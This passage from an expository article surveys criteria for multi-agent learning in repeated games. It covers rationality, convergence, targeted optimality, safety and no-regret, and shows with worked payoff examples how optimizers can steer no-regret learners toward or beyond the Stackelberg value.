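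The game of chicken from Powers and Shoham's tournament is a cleaner example. A lone darer gets 4 and the other player 1, so players who take turns daring average 2.5 each. If instead both use the same stationary strategy and dare with probability $p$, each earns

$$2 + p - 3p^2,$$

which is never more than 25/12, or about 2.08. Even that is not an equilibrium. When both players use the same equilibrium strategy, they dare two thirds of the time and earn only 4/3. In the other two equilibria, one player always dares and the other always yields. Their total is the same as when they take turns, but one player gets 4 and the other gets 1.

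Conitzer and Sandholm accept that players can do better by making their behavior depend on what the others did earlier. They defend the single-round equilibrium as a minimum that every learner should be able to reach, because anything more depends on how much the players value the future. Against Tit-for-Tat in the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating yields $3/(1-\gamma)$ at discount factor $\gamma$, and always defecting yields $4 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperating is at least as good only if $\gamma$ is 1/3 or more, and the same threshold applies when the alternative is defecting every other round. A learner that has to work for every discount factor must therefore be able to reach mutual defection.

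They also give two practical reasons. Designers often repeat a game only to train an agent, as when a soccer program plays many practice matches, and it makes little sense for the agent to reward or punish its opponent from one match to the next. Cooperation based on threats also requires players to have beliefs about what the others would do in many situations that may never arise.

The argument about discounting shows that a learner should be able to defect when the future counts for little, but not that it should defect when it knows that $\gamma$ is 0.9. The argument also doesn't apply to taking turns in chicken. If both players follow the schedule regardless of what the other does, they play an equilibrium of the single round every time, so neither could gain by deviating, whatever the discount factor. They fail the criteria only because their policies keep changing.

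### Payoffs, deadlines and equilibria

Powers and Shoham also object that the criteria constrain how a learner plays rather than what it earns. Fictitious players in Shapley's game never settle, so they fail the convergence criterion, yet they earn more than they would at the equilibrium. AWESOME players meet both criteria, but in the coin game they can settle on tossing fair coins and earn half of what they could get by agreeing on a side.

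Critics also object that the criteria don't limit how long a learner may take to meet them. This is the easiest flaw to fix, and later authors have fixed it by proving bounds on the number of samples a learner needs.

In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006), Shoham, Powers and Grenager ask whether anyone should be disturbed when learners fail to reach an equilibrium. They point to human rock-paper-scissors tournaments, where the winners never play the equilibrium strategy. The winner of the 2005 championship in Toronto said he tried to work out what his opponents were thinking.

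This is weaker evidence than it seems. If nobody could do better than chance, each entrant in a knockout tournament of that size would have about a 1 in 500 chance of winning, so a lack of equilibrium players among the champions could just mean that few enter. Shoham and colleagues themselves think equilibria are a better guide when the game is simple and the players repeat it many times, and they expect two computer programs to eventually approach the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

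Tuyls and Parsons, in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007), defend equilibria as natural places for learners to end up. They argue that if players return to a resting point of the replicator dynamic after any small disturbance, that point must be a Nash equilibrium. The argument works well in the prisoner's dilemma, where every path from a mixed strategy leads to mutual defection, but it doesn't help in matching pennies, where players who follow the dynamic circle the equilibrium.

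### Narrow classes of opponents

Bowling and Veloso's guarantees cover opponents who settle on a stationary strategy and, for convergence, mostly copies of the learner itself. Powers and colleagues argue that the designer should choose the class of opponents, which might be, for example, machines with at most $k$ internal states. Tit-for-Tat needs only two states, one for each move it might copy, but it is not stationary. Powers and colleagues also warn that a learner without guarantees against other opponents can be exploited, and they cite a 2002 program by Yu-Han Chang and Leslie Kaelbling that exploits policy hill-climbers.

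Shoham and colleagues call the criteria too weak, because many interesting opponents never settle on a stationary policy, and too strong, because a learner can't be expected to find an exact best response without tighter limits on what the opponent may do. The second objection is right, at least about the criteria as originally worded, which no algorithm can satisfy in matching pennies.

Conitzer and Sandholm consider an obvious question about stationary opponents: why would a sensible player keep using a strategy that isn't optimal? They give several reasons to expect such players:

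- People often write a program's strategy by hand, especially for complicated games, and the result is rarely optimal.
- The "opponent" may be a natural process with no goals, or an agent that is broken and can't change.
- Some agents stop improving once they earn enough to be satisfied. In chicken, an agent satisfied with 1 a round might yield forever.

Bowling and Veloso describe the two properties as minimal, meaning that a satisfactory algorithm must have both but may need more. This answers the objection that the criteria are too weak, but it does not address the examples in which a learner must give up payoff to meet them.

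### Learning and teaching

Shoham and colleagues' best-known objection is that an agent among other learners can't separate learning from teaching. They illustrate this with the following game, where each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player 1 more than Up whatever the column player does. But if the row player always plays Down, the column player learns to play Left, and the row player gets 2 and the column player 1. If the row player always plays Up, the column player learns to play Right, and both do better, with the row player getting 3 and the column player 2.

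Teaching lowers the row player's payoff at first. Suppose the column player uses fictitious play and has seen 1,000 rounds of Down. It prefers Right only once Up exceeds a third of the history, which takes another 500 rounds of Up. The row player earns 1 instead of 2 in each of those rounds, and then needs 500 rounds of earning 3 instead of 2 to recover the loss. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains would never make up for the loss.

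The rationality criterion rules out teaching of this kind. Once the column player settles on Right, the row player's only best response is Down, which earns 4. A rational row player must therefore switch to Down, and the column player then goes back to Left.

The teacher can also gain while leaving the learner worse off. If the row player chooses Up 34% of the time, the column player earns 0.68 from Right and 0.66 from Left, so it plays Right. The row player then averages 3.66, but the column player gets less than the 1 it would earn at the equilibrium.

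Stone, in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* (2007), replies that an agent can learn without a teacher, but teaching only makes sense if someone else is learning. Two teachers can do badly together. In chicken, if two "bully" agents each play "dare" to teach the other to yield, both get 0. This makes teaching a poor general rule, but it doesn't justify the rationality criterion, which forbids teaching even when the opponent is known to learn.

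Stone mainly objects to using game theory to describe the whole field. In simulated robot soccer, each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents, makes ten decisions a second, and has incomplete information. Nobody can compute an equilibrium for such a game, so a criterion based on best responses and equilibria gives a designer little guidance. Stone's own soccer agents learned how and where to pass without any explicit model of how their opponents would react. He adds that single-agent methods may be useful first attempts even where their assumptions fail.

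Conitzer and Sandholm call it "entirely sensible" to want an agent to steer the learning process toward an outcome good for the agent. They ask what role learning would then have, since a player could compute an equilibrium of the repeated game instead. One answer is that the player may not know the payoffs. Another is Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz's efficient learning equilibrium, which requires the learning algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium. A player who abandons its algorithm must stop benefiting after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially.

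### Which research goal the criteria serve

Shoham and colleagues think that researchers often judge algorithms by unsuitable standards because they don't say what the algorithms are for. They distinguish five agendas:

1. Computational work uses learning as a way to calculate properties of a game, such as its equilibria.
2. Descriptive work models how people, animals or organizations learn.
3. Normative work asks which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other.
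4. Cooperative prescriptive work designs agents that jointly control a system.
5. Non-cooperative prescriptive work designs an agent to earn a high reward among independent agents.

Shoham and colleagues place Bowling and Veloso's criteria in the fifth agenda. Rationality fits there because it requires a best response to a specified class of opponents. Convergence fits less well, since they say that reaching an equilibrium is not a goal in itself for an agent in that agenda. It fits the computational agenda better, where an algorithm that always reaches an equilibrium in self-play is a method for finding one. It also suits the cooperative agenda, where one designer can give every agent the same algorithm, although that designer would care which equilibrium the agents reach.

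The criteria fail as a normative standard. In the teaching game, two copies of an algorithm that is rational and convergent in self-play must reach the only equilibrium, where the row player earns 2. If the row player instead always plays Up, the rational column player settles on Right, and the row player earns 3. Therefore, no algorithm that meets both criteria in this game is in equilibrium with itself when players care about their long-run average payoffs.

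Tuyls and Parsons doubt that research divides so neatly. They compare the field to a stew whose ingredients flavor each other, and they find the mixtures most interesting. Wei and colleagues describe one such mixture, a market where only some traders may follow the recommended algorithm.

### Targeted optimality, compatibility and safety

Powers and Shoham's replacement criteria are requirements on average payoff, with a deadline. They apply to two-player repeated games in which both players know the payoffs. The designer first chooses a target class of opponents. Let $k$ be the number of outcomes in the game and $b$ the largest difference between two payoffs. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\delta > 0$ there must be a time $T_0$, polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $k$ and $b$, such that after any number of rounds above $T_0$ the following hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

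- **Targeted optimality.** Against an opponent in the target class, the average payoff is at least $V_{BR} - \varepsilon$, where $V_{BR}$ is the value of a best response to that opponent.
- **Compatibility.** In self-play, the average payoff is at least $V_{selfPlay} - \varepsilon$. To find $V_{selfPlay}$, one discards every Nash equilibrium that another equilibrium Pareto-dominates, meaning that no player does worse in the other equilibrium and at least one does better. $V_{selfPlay}$ is the player's lowest payoff in those that remain.
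- **Safety.** Against any opponent, the average payoff is at least $V_{security} - \varepsilon$, where $V_{security} = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} EV(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the most that the player can guarantee itself.

Nothing here requires a policy to settle. But compatibility is weaker than Powers and Shoham's own examples would suggest.

| Game | Security value | Payoff that compatibility requires | Best equal payoff for both players |
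|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Coin game that pays both players a dollar for matching | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the coin game, compatibility rules out the poor equilibrium in which both players toss fair coins. In the other two games, compatibility requires nothing beyond safety, so two players could defect forever in the prisoner's dilemma and still meet all three criteria for stationary opponents.

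The algorithm that Powers and Shoham entered in their tournament meets the criteria when the target class is stationary opponents. Its bullying strategy is the mixed strategy that earns the most if the opponent best-responds to it. Play goes as follows:

1. The learner plays the bullying strategy for a fixed number of rounds.
2. It continues for a second period. In each round in which its recent average is well below what bullying should earn, it switches with a small probability to a best response to the opponent's past play.
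3. At the end of this period, it compares the opponent's action frequencies in the opening rounds with those in the latest rounds. If they are close, it treats the opponent as stationary and plays a best response from then on.
4. If they differ and bullying is working, it keeps bullying. Otherwise it best-responds to recent play.
5. Whenever its overall average falls below the security value by more than a small margin, it plays the minimax strategy for a while.

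The random switch in step 2 lets two copies of the algorithm coordinate. In chicken, both start by daring and earn 0. Eventually one of them usually switches first and yields. The one that still dares then earns 4 and the other earns 1, which is enough for compatibility.

The required time $T_0$ is proportional to $(b/\varepsilon)^3 / \delta$. In chicken, $b = 4$, so coming within 0.1 of the target payoffs with 95% probability takes 1.28 million rounds times a constant. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes $T_0$ eight times as long, but it is still a definite deadline.

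### More players and opponents with memory

The 2007 version by Powers and colleagues, called guarded optimality, covers any number of players. It divides them into those who use the algorithm, those in the target class, and the rest, who may do anything, including work together against the others. After an initial period of experimentation, the players who use the algorithm must earn payoffs they could not all improve on, given the worst the third group can do. This covers the case of Ann, Bob and Carl, which Bowling and Veloso's criteria leave out.

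The guarantee starts only after the period of experimentation because a learner's first moves can permanently reduce the payoffs available to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, one possible opponent cooperates until the learner defects, then defects forever. Another cooperates until the learner cooperates, then defects forever. Whatever the learner does in round one, it loses any chance of later cooperation from one of them.

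With two players, guarded optimality reduces to targeted optimality, safety and a stronger form of compatibility, in which the average payoffs in self-play must be Pareto-efficient. This requirement rules out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because both players would earn more if both cooperated.

The first algorithm that meets this standard, PCM(S), uses a signal to recognize copies of itself. Each copy plays one action for a fixed number of rounds and then a different one for the same number, which a stationary player is very unlikely to do by chance. With two players, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the proof requires about 1,150 rounds for each half of the signal. Copies that recognize each other choose a repeating sequence of joint strategies that maximizes their total payoff, and they keep checking that everyone follows it. A learner that finds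 no partner plays its security strategy.

In experiments with many types of two-player games, PCM(S) averaged 0.496 in self-play and WoLF-PHC averaged 0.389. With four players, they averaged 0.559 and 0.292. Much of PCM(S)'s advantage comes from recognizing copies of itself, which doesn't help a learner cooperate with a player using a different algorithm.

A second algorithm, PCM(A), extends the target class to opponents whose actions depend on the last $k$ rounds, such as Tit-for-Tat, for which $k = 1$. The learner counts what the opponent does after each history of length $k$ and computes a best response to that pattern. Against Tit-for-Tat, it can learn that cooperating is followed by cooperation and choose to cooperate.

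Targeting opponents that condition on the last $k$ rounds requires a long exploration period. With $n$ players and $M$ actions each, there are $M^{nk}$ histories of length $k$. Two players with two actions have 4 histories at $k = 1$ and about a million at $k = 10$. Powers and colleagues note that no algorithm can avoid exponential exploration in general, because an opponent might play in a desirable way after only one of these histories. In their experiments, targeting a memory of two rounds instead of one improved payoffs only slightly, and training took much longer.

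For two-player games, they added a teaching stage based on Godfather, a strategy by Michael Littman and Peter Stone. Among the outcomes that give the opponent at least its security value, a player using Godfather picks the one with the highest payoff for itself. The player plays its part of that outcome, and if the opponent doesn't, the player holds the opponent to its security value until it complies. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is Tit-for-Tat. In the teaching game, a row player using Godfather would aim for Up and Right.

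An opponent can exploit a player's safety. A safe player in chicken must earn about 1 a round even against an opponent who always dares, which it can do only by nearly always yielding. An opponent who knows the player is safe can therefore earn about 4 a round by always daring. If two safe algorithms were in equilibrium, both would have to earn at least 4, but their combined payoff can never exceed 5. Powers and colleagues conclude that safety is incompatible with Brafman and Tennenholtz's learning equilibrium. They accept the conflict because an opponent who studies their algorithm may choose to cooperate with it, and in hostile games the learner still gets its security value.

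### No regret as a rival criterion

The no-regret criterion, which game theorists also call universal consistency, avoids two of the objections because it concerns payoff instead of behavior and applies against every opponent. It also implies safety.

Like rationality, the no-regret criterion rules out cooperating with Tit-for-Tat. Suppose a player cooperates with Tit-for-Tat for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and earns 300. The regret formula holds Tit-for-Tat's moves fixed at cooperation, so constant defection scores 400 and the player's regret is 100. Constant defection would actually have earned 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 103 in total. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in nearly every round, and it earns about 1 a round instead of 3.

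Powers and colleagues suggest measuring regret against richer strategies that take the opponent's reactions into account, and cite early work on this. Conitzer and Sandholm call vanishing regret an admirable goal but note that it doesn't imply their own requirement.

### Leading a learner

An opponent can also lead a no-regret learner. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied a player they call the optimizer, who knows that the other player is learning. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could earn by publicly committing to a mixed strategy if the other player best-responds. In the teaching game, the row player has a Stackelberg value of 11/3 and approaches it by choosing Up slightly more than a third of the time.

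They proved that the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner in a two-player game, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The optimizer plays a fixed strategy close to its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted so that the learner has a single best response, which a no-regret learner must play in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The same strategy works against a rational learner, because a fixed strategy is stationary. According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), playing a learner is therefore at least as good as playing another optimizer, since the Stackelberg value is never below the optimizer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that the guarantee fails with three players.

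The optimizer can earn even more against some learners. Deng and colleagues call a learner mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below that of another action. Multiplicative weights is one example. In the game below, the optimizer chooses the row, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
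| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid. A changing strategy gets around this. Suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far, and they play 10,000 rounds:

1. The optimizer plays Top for 5,000 rounds. The learner plays Left and earns 500. By then Mid would have earned −5,000 and Right 0.
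2. The optimizer switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 a round, so its total falls to 0 after 500 more rounds, and the learner changes to Right.
3. Mid now earns 1 a round, but it needs the rest of the game to make up its deficit. The learner stays on Right for the last 4,500 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each.

The optimizer averages 90 cents a round, while the learner earns 0 overall. Playing Mid or Right throughout would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret, but it would have earned 4,500 more by playing Mid in the final stage. Rationality does not protect the learner either, because the optimizer can take its profit long before its policy settles, and its policy may never settle.

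Deng and colleagues proved that the optimizer's long-run average payoff can't exceed the Stackelberg value in zero-sum games or when the learner has only two actions. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025), however, describes a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues that a seller in repeated auctions can take the full value of an item from a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm. A strategic buyer would have kept part of that value.

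Computing the best way to lead a learner is hard in general. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), proved that for a broad class of mean-based learners, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions, even if the optimizer knows the learner's rule exactly. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026), reached a similar conclusion for learners that best-respond to the opponent's action counts, as fictitious play does, but gave exact methods for cases where the game or the learner's memory is small.

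These results give a learner little protection, because an optimizer can profit without the best possible plan, and a good plan is easy to find in a small game like the one above. A learner may be safer if the optimizer doesn't know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that an optimizer without this knowledge can't learn to steer a general no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome, although it can if it knows more about the learner's algorithm.

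### Learners that resist being led

The learner in the example would have done better by tracking its swap regret, a more detailed measure of past play. Swap regret is how much a player could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another, throughout the rounds in which it played that action. The learner's swap regret is 4,500, because it should have played Mid whenever it played Right. A learner whose average swap regret goes to zero would detect this soon after switching to Right, since it would judge Right only by the rounds in which it played Right.

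Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can earn no more than the Stackelberg value, on average, against any learner with no swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In each group that makes up more than a negligible share of the game, the learner's action must be nearly a best response to the optimizer's average play in that group. The optimizer therefore earns at most about the Stackelberg value in each such group, and so overall. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proves the converse, that if no optimizer can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret algorithm, the algorithm must also have no swap regret.

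The protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a game in which the leader earns $1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns a small amount $\varepsilon$ if the leader plays Up and the learner plays Right, and nothing otherwise. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. If $\varepsilon$ is one cent, a learner whose average regret is still half a cent a round may let the leader earn 50 cents a round.

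*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) proposes a different test. An algorithm passes if no other algorithm does at least as well against every optimizer and substantially better against some. Algorithms with no swap regret pass, unlike multiplicative weights, but they still can't cooperate with Tit-for-Tat because having no swap regret implies having no regret. The no-swap-regret guarantee also limits only what the opponent can gain and doesn't require the learner's policy to converge.

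*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (November 2026) extends non-manipulability to groups of learners. A group is jointly non-manipulable if, in the long run, a single optimizer facing all of them does not gain by adapting its play instead of committing to a fixed mixed strategy.

Other researchers build learners that also try to lead their opponents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA, a 2018 method in which each agent models how its actions will change its opponent's next learning step, and M-FOS, a 2022 method that works without the explicit model. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains the learning rule itself. In each of six rounds, the researchers freeze the rule and train an exploiter that sees the learner's current policy and moves after it. They then continue training the rule against a mixture of these exploiters,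 simple learners, fixed strategies and copies of itself. This approach is close to what Powers and colleagues wanted from a learner, but it relies on training against likely opponents rather than on a proof.

In games where players have limited budgets, as advertisers do in online auctions, a learner can't guarantee low regret against every opponent. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) therefore sets the learner two separate goals, to resist manipulation and to do well during every stretch of play in which its opponent's behavior is stationary. The second goal resembles Bowling and Veloso's rationality, but the opponent only has to stay stationary for a while, and the learner has to do well during that time instead of in the limit.
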